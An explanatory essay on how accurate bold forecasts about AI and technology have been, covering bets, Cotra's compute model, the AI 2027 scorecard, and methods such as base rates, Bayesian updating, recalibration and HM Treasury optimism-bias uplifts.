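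In January 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on his labor economics midterm, Bryan Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" was 95% or more. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, bet Caplan $500 that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms.

GPT-4 retook the test three months later and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that base rates had led him to the wrong forecast. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. To check whether GPT-4 had simply seen the old exam, he gave it one from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the top score.

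Caplan did not concede in 2023. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and the terms give him until 2029 to set the exams. The Metaculus question *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was still open in October 2024. A prediction market shown on the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put Caplan's chances at 7%. The bet had no formal result by then, but Barnett was right about what it was meant to test, almost six years early. One loss in 24 bets would still closely fit Caplan's 95% base rate.

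People who expected a lot from AI have also lost bets by being too cautious. Yudkowsky, who has long warned of superhuman AI, wrote in a comment on Econlib (2017) that he had lost a multi-thousand-dollar bet against AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The superforecasters also expected AlphaGo to lose. Barnett lost a bet that AI would not reach a set of milestones by 2026. He later said that his timelines had been too long, and that he hadn't noticed that past trends pointed to his losing.

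### One wrong number in Cotra's model

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that many people used as a reference point for the next few years. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when anyone could afford it. The median date was in the 2050s, somewhat earlier than AI researchers had predicted in 2016.

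*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, reviews Cotra's model. (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.) Cotra got spending on AI and the price of computation about right but underestimated how fast researchers would improve their algorithms to do more with the same computation. The model had this efficiency growing about 30% a year, and later estimates put the growth at about 200%.

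Cotra based the 30% mainly on a study of image-recognition systems, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought progress would be faster on narrow tests than towards human-level AI. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard problems than on easy ones like the image test, so the adjustment went in the wrong direction.

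A simplified version shows the effect on the date. Suppose that AI needed a trillion times as much effective computation as it had in 2020, and that effective computation grows at a constant rate.

| Assumption | Growth in effective computation | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 30% a year, as in the model | 3.6-fold a year | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve 68% a year, as in the image study | 4.7-fold a year | 2038 |
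| Algorithms improve 200% a year | 8.3-fold a year | 2033 |
| The same, with the actual growth in computation | 10.7-fold a year | 2032 |

When John Crox put the corrected figures into researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those most forecasters in the field now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for very uncertain quantities.

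Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so only the inputs to the forecasts have been checked against what happened. The forecast of human-level AI in the 2050s looks wrong mainly because newer forecasts disagree with it.

### Did events keep pace with *AI 2027*?

The boldest detailed forecast that anyone has graded is probably *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution. They described AI taking over its own research in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought it more likely than not that events would happen later than in the story.

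In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Late |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Late |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | – | Lower than predicted | Late |
| Computing power | – | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | On pace |
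| AI agents that impress but struggle to find wide use | Mid-2025 | Much as described | On pace |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly early |

The overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging the predictions individually instead of by category gives 75%. In July 2026, with more data, the project revised its estimate to about 75%.

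The grade for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete also depends on whether progress is compared with the scenario's forecasting model or with the graph that readers saw in 2025, which contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace that the model implied, but only 66% of the pace shown on the graph.

In November 2026 the bold forecasters found that they had been too cautious about how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR, which measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. Less than three months before, the probability of this had been below 4% in even the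 most aggressive version of their model.

METR was very uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold. At 1.3-fold, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. The same group was late on one set of measures and early on another within a year, so the 65% figure is a weak guide to how its next forecasts will do.

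### What did forecasters expect of AI in mathematics?

In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize.

Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1968 was almost 60 years early if only a famous result counts. A more generous reading would count the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a theorem-proving program settled in 1996, but the forecast would still be 28 years early.

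Modern forecasters have been too cautious. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a median of about 43 years until AI could routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. When Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers in 2023, the typical respondent thought it would take more than ten years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved a long-standing problem three years later.

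One famous proof settles the 2023 question but not the 2016 question, which required AI to prove theorems "routinely" and to come up with them itself.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, publicly mocked inflated claims about AI, and the discussion led him to bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a leading journal by 2030. He offered odds of three to one, which implies that he gave AI a chance of no more than about 25%. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026, more than three years before the deadline.

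### Have forecasts about jobs and the economy done worse?

The best-known bold AI forecasts that failed were about products and jobs. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. By then Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week, but only in a few American cities.

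AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. One was correct, as an AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

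One in five is a low success rate, but the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to include the most exaggerated. The failures also differ in kind. The prediction that AI would be smarter than any human was wrong about ability, while the one about radiologists combined a claim about ability with one about employment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report that AI has changed the job a great deal without replacing radiologists.

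The same page cites a report that Meta dropped a plan to cut some teams by 60% and replace workers with AI agents, but also a Stanford study that found a 19% fall in entry-level employment in the fields AI affects most. AI may be affecting jobs later than people predicted, and in a different way.

Forecasters sometimes underestimate AI's economic effects as well as its capabilities. Even the bullish respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue. Software companies can sell access to a better model within weeks, but replacing radiologists requires hospitals, insurers and regulators to change how they work, which takes much longer whatever the software can do.

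Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. Since they are 69 years apart, at least one of them can't be taken at face value.

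The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

That month Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, but when Epoch graded the work against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

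The two results are compatible, because work can be 82% of the way to a standard on every task and meet it on none. If someone had predicted in 2025 that AI would do "most of a researcher's job" by the end of 2026, they could cite the 82% as support, and a critic could cite the zero as evidence that the prediction failed.

Economists and forecasters have begun to bet on the economy. Under the bet described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Fourfold growth over 20 years would require about 7.2% a year. At these stakes, the bet is worthwhile for Karnofsky if he thinks his chance of winning is above one in six.

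EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes another bet, on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against.

### How far apart are forecasters in December 2026?

Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has moved his forecasts in both directions since publishing it. Early in 2026 he expected that AI would be able to fully automate coding in 2029, but by April he had moved the date to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1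 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

Different definitions can't explain the gap, because the panel's milestone sounds easier, yet its date is about 20 years later. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the panel answered before METR's estimate came out. But in August, also before that estimate, Kokotajlo gave even odds that an AI able to replace the best researchers would exist before 2029.

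Neither bold nor cautious forecasts about AI have a clearly better record. Superforecasters in 2022 greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress, while progress in the first year of *AI 2027* ran at 65–75% of the predicted speed. Short-range accuracy has so far told us little about who is right over the long range. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on its 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

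The next results will also be much stronger evidence in one direction than the other. One question from the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

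## How large should a discount for boldness be?

No single discount would have suited all of Heinlein's predictions about space travel, the projections of solar costs and the 2022 forecasts of AI test scores. But a reader can assess each claim the same way, by asking what the forecaster has already allowed for, starting from a base rate, updating on the evidence, and correcting for the forecaster's track record if there is one.

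### What has the forecaster already allowed for?

A calibrated forecaster's 10% already takes into account how often such claims fail. A reader who cuts it to 5% because "claims like this usually fail" counts that failure rate twice, and will see twice as many of the claims come true as expected.

How a forecaster reached a number often shows whether it needs a discount. Someone who started from a base rate has already allowed for how rare the event is, but someone who relied on a model of the technology, or on how convincing the story sounded, may not have. A consensus forecast may need to be moved away from the base rate instead, since averages of forecasts are often too close to it.

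### From a base rate to a probability

The next step is to choose a reference class. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, a guide for British transport planners, Flyvbjerg (2004) advised choosing one broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its members resemble the case at hand.

Suppose a company predicts that its new battery will beat the trend by a huge margin within ten years. AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps occur at a rate of about 1% per decade for a given trend. If we use that rate, the odds that the company is right start at 1 to 99.

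The reader then updates on the evidence, using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the company has a prototype that did very well in an independent test. If 60% of technologies that are about to jump produce such a result, and 3% of other technologies do, the ratio is 20. The odds become 20 to 99, or a probability of 17%.

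Further evidence changes the odds only if it adds information. A newspaper article about the same test has a ratio of about 1, so it leaves the odds almost unchanged. If a rival laboratory repeats the result, and a repeat is three times as likely for a real breakthrough as for a false alarm, the odds rise to 60 to 99, a probability of 38%.

If the company itself gives a 60% chance, the reader can work out how strong its evidence would need to be. Getting from 1% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of about 150, which means evidence about 150 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The reader can then ask the company what that evidence is, which is more useful than telling it that the claim sounds extreme.

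The base rate is the weak point. Sempere's list of technologies gave a rate of about 1% a year since 1750, or 9.6% per decade. With that base rate, the first test result alone raises the probability to 68% instead of 17%. It would be more careful to give both figures.

A reader who starts from a base rate for large jumps has already accounted for the size of the claim. Lowering the 17% because the claim is bold would count its size twice.

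### Correcting for a forecaster's record

If a forecaster has given probabilities for many past claims, a reader can measure their errors and correct for them. Guthrie and Franck use a formula with two adjustable numbers, γ (gamma) and δ (delta):

logit(*p*′) = γ × logit(*p*) + log δ

Here *p* is the stated probability, *p*′ is the corrected one, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 for 50%, −1.39 for 20% and +1.39 for 80%. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

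corrected odds = δ × (stated odds)^γ

δ multiplies all the odds by the same amount, so a value below 1 lowers every probability. γ changes how spread out the probabilities are. A value below 1 pulls them towards 50%, and a value above 1 pushes them towards 0% and 100%. If both equal 1, nothing changes.

Guthrie and Franck simulated forecasters with different bad habits. The table shows the correction that undoes each habit.

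| Forecaster | Habit | Correction | A stated 20% becomes | A stated 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | None | None | 20% | 60% |
| Biased | Doubles the odds of everything | δ = 0.5 | 11% | 43% |
| Boaster | Pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100% | γ = 0.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Hedger | Pulls probabilities towards 50% | γ = 4 | 0.4% | 84% |

Correcting for the boaster's overconfidence raises their 20% forecast to 33%, because overconfident people are also too sure that unlikely things won't happen. A forecaster's general overconfidence is therefore a reason to lower their 60% claims, but not their 20% claims. Lowering the 20% claims requires evidence that the forecaster leans towards "yes".

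To fit γ and δ, a researcher finds the values that would have made the actual outcomes most probable, given the forecaster's past probabilities. This is the same as minimising the log score. The method assumes independent outcomes, so claims that fail together make the forecaster look worse than the evidence justifies.

Guthrie and Franck tried this on the website FiveThirtyEight's predictions for all 868 regular-season games of the 2020–21 National Hockey League season. The best fit had a γ of 1.40, which widened the range of the predictions from 26–78% to 18–84%, so the originals had been slightly too timid. For an imaginary forecaster who picked probabilities at random, the best fit had a γ of 0.07, which narrowed the range to 51–56%.

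Guthrie and Franck then used a method they call boldness-recalibration, where boldness means the spread of the probabilities. The user chooses how sure to be that the adjusted forecasts are calibrated, say 95%, and the method finds the most spread-out forecasts that meet this standard. FiveThirtyEight's predictions could then range from 10% to 91%. The Brier score improved slightly, from 0.236 to 0.233, but it was measured on the same games used for the fit.

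Most people who make bold claims have far fewer than 868 graded forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) handles small samples by mixing two fits, one for the particular group of questions and one for all questions. With *n* past outcomes, the group's own fit gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 50), which would be 17% for 10 outcomes and 50% for 50.

A borrowed correction can make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested one from earlier work on AI forecasts, which moved probabilities away from 50% (γ of about 1.73) on the theory that language models hedge towards 50%. It worsened the Brier score by 1.7%.

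*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) fitted the formula to one AI forecasting system on two sets of questions. Both fits cut a 60% forecast to about 43–44%, but one raised a 20% forecast to 22% and the other raised it to 28%. A simpler rule worked better on both sets. It moved forecasts above 30% halfway down to 30%, and forecasts below 30% a fifth of the way up to it.

The researchers also reweighted the questions so that the share whose answer was "yes" ranged from 10% to 90%. The rule still helped at every level, as long as they replaced the 30% with an estimate of the new base rate. The forecaster's overconfidence carried over between kinds of question but the base rate did not, so a reader with a good estimate of someone's overconfidence still needs a new base rate for each kind of claim.

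### A claim stated at 20%

Suppose a futurist gives a bold claim a 20% chance, and the only track record we have is that of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Arb's grades gave an odds ratio for each of them, comparing their difficult predictions with their easier ones. We use the ratio as δ, leave γ at 1, and multiply the stated odds by δ. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, so a ratio of 0.84 lowers the odds to 0.21, or a chance of about 17%.

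| Record used | Odds ratio | The 20% claim becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Heinlein | 0.09 | 2% |
| All three together | 0.84 | 17% |
| Asimov | 1.3 | 24% |
| Clarke | 1.7 | 30% |

The main result is that the correction could fall anywhere in a wide range, from cutting the claim to a tenth of its stated probability to raising it by half. The pooled ratio alone, with its margin of error, gives a range of 11% to 27%.

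The choice of record can also make the estimate circular. A reader who already thinks the futurist is a crank will choose Heinlein, and then the 2% only reflects that opinion. A reader who has no idea which of the three the futurist resembles could average their results, which gives about 19%, almost no discount.

A more basic problem is that these ratios may not apply to a stated 20%. The three writers gave no probabilities, so the ratios can't show whether a stated 20% was too high. If the futurist chose 20% because the claim was bold, multiplying by 0.84 counts the boldness twice.

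The ratio is appropriate when the stated probability ignores boldness. For example, a company might give each of its research projects a 20% chance because a fifth of its past projects succeeded. Its most ambitious project probably deserves a different figure, and the ratio between the success rates of ambitious and ordinary projects is the right kind of correction. A ratio from the company's own projects would be much better than one from a science-fiction writer's predictions.

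### What do long shots on betting markets show?

Betting markets, unlike the futurists' records, give rough probabilities in the form of prices. On the website Polymarket, people trade tokens that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 8 cents implies a chance of about 8%. Gamblers have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias.

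Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, measured this bias using 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what buyers of tokens costing less than 10 cents would have earned by holding them until the markets resolved. The last column applies each result to an 8-cent token, which is only a rough guide because returns may differ between 1-cent and 9-cent tokens.

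| How they averaged the returns | Average return | Implied chance at 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | 6.5% |
| Every question counts equally | −6.3% | 7.5% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | 8.3% |

An event can contain many questions, such as one for each candidate in an election. Long shots did worse in events with many questions and in those that attracted the most money, so the discount disappears when each event counts once. The uncertainty around the 19.3% loss is also wide enough to include no loss. In sports, long shots made money, and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had found the bias reversed in betting on baseball and ice hockey.

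Even the largest of these discounts would only lower 8% to 6.5%, so a long shot would still be treated as possible. But these markets cover only about three years, and their traders lose money when they are wrong, whereas people who make bold claims about the distant future rarely do.

### Shrinking a claimed tenfold effect

Some bold claims are about size, such as "this will make workers ten times as productive". A reader can shrink the size towards what is typical, using the same formula as for the stock analysts. Effects that multiply are best measured on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall are equally extreme:

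log(best estimate) = log(typical effect) + *r* × [log(claimed effect) − log(typical effect)]

As before, *r* is the reliability of the claim. A researcher could estimate it by plotting the logarithms of past results against the logarithms of the claims and measuring the slope. For example, if similar technologies typically had no effect and effects claimed to be tenfold typically turned out to be 3.2-fold, *r* would be 0.5.

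The table shows the best estimate for a claimed tenfold effect.

| Reliability | If the typical effect is no change | If the typical effect is threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 0.8 | 6.3-fold | 7.9-fold |

The forecast you shrink a bold claim towards matters as much as the reliability you give the claim. A tenfold fall in the cost of solar power over ten years would have sounded absurd in 2010. A reliability of 0.5 shrinks that claim halfway on a log scale, which gives a 3.2-fold fall if you shrink towards no change. Continuing the trend would have given a fall of nearly threefold, and shrinking halfway towards that gives about 5.4-fold, close to the actual fivefold fall. One case can't establish that 0.5 was the right reliability, but it shows why a reader should shrink towards the trend when there is one.

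The 3.2-fold estimate is also a median, so the true effect is as likely to be above it as below it. If the estimate is typically off by a factor of about three in either direction, and errors on the logarithmic scale follow a bell curve, the average of the possible effects is about 6.1-fold, because a few very large possibilities pull it up. The average is the right figure for judging how much the claim matters overall, so the discount for that purpose is much smaller.

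### How the UK Treasury corrects for optimism

The British government has corrected its cost forecasts for public projects in this way for over 20 years. HM Treasury's guide to judging spending proposals, *The Green Book 2026*, requires officials to add an explicit allowance for optimism at the start. A department should base the allowance on its own past forecast errors. If it has no such data, it can use the standard figures in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from a 2002 study of large public projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

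| Type of project | Starting addition to the capital cost | Starting addition to the building time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 54% |

These additions, called uplifts, are the average past overruns against estimates made at an early stage of planning. Building and civil engineering projects get a larger uplift if they are "non-standard", meaning innovative, mostly unique or very complex, so the Treasury in effect discounts bolder projects more. The uplift for an innovative laboratory is about twice that for an ordinary office block. But the non-standard group also includes cramped sites and refurbishments, so the gap doesn't measure innovation alone.

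The Treasury also tries to avoid counting the same risk twice. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a non-standard engineering project has an estimated cost of £100 million, and officials add £66 million to allow for optimism. They then find a specific risk that would cost £30 million, and spend £10 million to prevent it. The estimate rises to £110 million, but the allowance falls to £36 million because it no longer needs to cover that risk. The Department for Transport's guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, recommends keeping some allowance even when planners have identified the risks well.

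Flyvbjerg's 2004 guide replaced the standard figures for transport with reference class forecasting. Planners find a group of similar finished projects, work out how far each one exceeded its budget, and place the new project within that range. The amount they add to the estimate depends on how much risk of overspending they will accept. For a road estimated at £100 million, the guide recommended a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £132 million for an 80% chance.

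Flyvbjerg warned that placing a project within the range takes judgement, which allows optimism to bias the estimate again. The uplift can also weaken cost control if managers treat the extra money as theirs to spend.

In 2020 the consultancy Oxford Global Projects revised the figures with much more data, in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*.

| | Projects studied | Uplift for an even chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
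|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 2004 | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Roads, 2020 | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Rail, 2004 | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Rail, 2020 | 355 | 19% | 60% |

The correction for a typical rail project halved when the sample grew from 46 projects, which had seemed enough to base policy on. Oxford Global Projects also found that estimates made at earlier stages needed a much larger uplift to have an 80% chance of covering the final cost, up to 121% for rail, but the same uplift to have an even chance. Earlier estimates were therefore more uncertain, but typically no more optimistic.

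IT projects had a median overrun of zero but an average overrun of 42%, because a minority had very large overruns. A discount based on the typical project would have missed nearly all of the extra cost.

These corrections can be tested. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail estimates with uplifts and contingencies were reasonably accurate, with costs rising by only 7% on average. The department still decided to revise its figures.

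### Why project costs allow a firmer correction

Planners learn something about the size of the bias in cost estimates from every finished project, such as a railway that was budgeted at £100 million and cost £130 million. But if a claim given a 1% chance fails, that one failure is almost no evidence of whether 1% was accurate. To measure a success rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, a researcher would need around 1,500 independent claims.

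The direction of the error is also clearer for rail and road budgets than for bold forecasts. Seven in ten rail projects and eight in ten road projects went over budget, so an uplift will usually move the estimate in the right direction. Bold forecasts have erred in both directions, as Tetlock's forecasters did on nuclear states and borders.

With enough cases, planners can also check whether the projects in a reference class are similar enough to group together. Oxford Global Projects found no significant difference between cost overruns on British and foreign rail projects, so it recommended using all of them. It considered fewer than 20 projects too few for a reference class. For many bold claims about technology, nobody can find 20 comparable cases, and people who try will disagree about what counts as comparable.

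HM Treasury's advice for cases without data suits bold claims better than its uplifts do. Mott MacDonald couldn't find enough data to estimate how far projects' benefits fall short of forecasts, so the Treasury told officials to calculate "switching values" instead. A switching value is how far an estimate would have to change to change the decision.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, and a reader would prepare for it if the chance were above 5%. Discounting the forecast changes the reader's decision only if the right odds ratio is below 0.21, and of the three science-fiction writers only Heinlein had one that low. If the reader would prepare only for a chance above 15%, a ratio of 0.7 is enough to change the decision, and the pooled record of the three writers is consistent with a ratio that low.

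## Is a boldness discount biased against transformative AI?

A discount for boldness can be right on average and still be wrong about AI. Suppose forecasters make 1,000 bold claims and give each a 20% chance. Of these, 900 are based only on enthusiasm, and 5% of those come true. The other 100 extend a measured trend, and 20% of those come true. That makes 65 true claims, so a reader who cuts every forecast to 6.5% is right on average but gives the 100 trend-based claims only about a third of their actual chance.

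A boldness discount is therefore biased against AI claims only if they belong to a group that does better than other bold claims and readers can recognise that group before anyone knows the outcomes. The second condition is harder to show, because most people who make a bold claim think theirs is an exception.

### Why scores hardly punish too much doubt

A reader who discounts too heavily may not find out from the usual scores. Suppose that 5 out of 100 bold claims come true.

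| Probability given to each claim | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | Infinite |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.215 |

If events happen 5% of the time, forecasting 1% makes them look five times rarer than they are, but it worsens the Brier score by only 0.0016, or about 3%. The Brier penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the gap, here 0.04², so forecasting 56% when the true probability is 60% adds the same penalty. For the 5% events, a forecast of 0% gets the same Brier score as a forecast of 10%.

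If each claim has a 5% chance of coming true, forecasting 1% instead of 5% makes the expected log score 21% worse, and forecasting 0% makes it infinitely bad if any claim comes true. But until a claim comes true, someone who forecasts 1% will be ahead on both the log score and the Brier score. If the claims are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 comes true. One success would cancel the lead built up over 39 failures on the log score, or 32 on the Brier score.

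Transformative AI is an extreme case because it would arrive only once. Someone who predicts every year that it won't arrive that year will be right every time except possibly once.

### The case for a large discount

AI has a long history of failed predictions, from Simon's in the 1960s to recent ones about radiologists. The predictions people hear about are also a biased sample. Suppose ten people estimate the chance that a technology will transform the economy by 2040, and their answers range from 1% to 30%. The person who said 30% has the most reason to write a book, and a reader who sees only that book will think informed people put the chance at 30%.

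Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task, would arrive within five years. The three companies see the same progress and all benefit from excitement about it, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. But the companies also know the technology well. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* points out that the people who correctly predicted recent AI progress were largely the ones building it.

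In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument for expecting slow change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both normal and transformative. They argue that AI affects society when people use it, which requires companies to turn models into products, users to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws to adapt. Each step has its own speed limit, which better models don't remove. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

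In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reported in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. They also noted that the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The ChatGPT example also supports the other side. Use of thinking models jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose a suitable model automatically. The earlier delay came partly from a menu that most people ignored. A software update fixed that problem, but hospitals can't change their procedures so easily.

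Software engineering is a better test because AI has spread through it quickly. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. In September 2026 Narayanan observed that these teams still needed engineers and shipped software only moderately faster, and that it was unclear whether users were better off. He thinks we should expect the same when AI takes over research tasks, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks, which would limit the pace.

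Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they doubt that society will change as fast or that AI will soon do research by itself. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They think AI is progressing faster on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones.

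So their work supports a large discount for the claim that AI will transform the economy within a few years, but hardly any for claims about test scores. They have also made cautious forecasts that can fail, such as that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against the prediction but doesn't settle the matter, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests.

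Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", because their views all rest on the same account of how technology changes society. That is a reason not to treat their arguments for slow change as independent.

### How heavy is the burden of proof?

Karnofsky accepts that "too wild" is a reasonable first reaction, and tries to work out how strong the evidence must be to overcome it. His boldest claim is that this could be the most important century in history. He gives about a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. If it comes, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplied together, these come to at least about 17%, so he had already given each bolder claim a lower probability.

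The case against him starts with how many centuries humans have existed, which is between 500 and 50,000, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Karnofsky replies that this isn't an average century. If there is a 10% chance that people launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century when it happens. He adds that today's economic growth can't continue for thousands of years, because at 2% a year the economy would be about 10^69 times its present size in 8,000 years.

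By Bayes' rule, raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Raising it from 1 in 100,000 takes evidence about 18,000 times as likely. So the choice between these starting points changes the strength of evidence required 100-fold before anyone considers evidence about AI.

Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would lead people who really did live in the most important century to conclude that they didn't. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a reasonable rule can give the wrong answer in rare cases. Everyone who buys a lottery ticket should expect to lose, even the eventual winner, who should change their mind after seeing the winning number. Starting with a low probability is therefore not a bias, as long as evidence can raise it.

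But the evidence must concern a definite claim. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"* argues that Karnofsky's claims are vague and seem to shift. If so, nobody can tell how much any piece of evidence should raise their probability.

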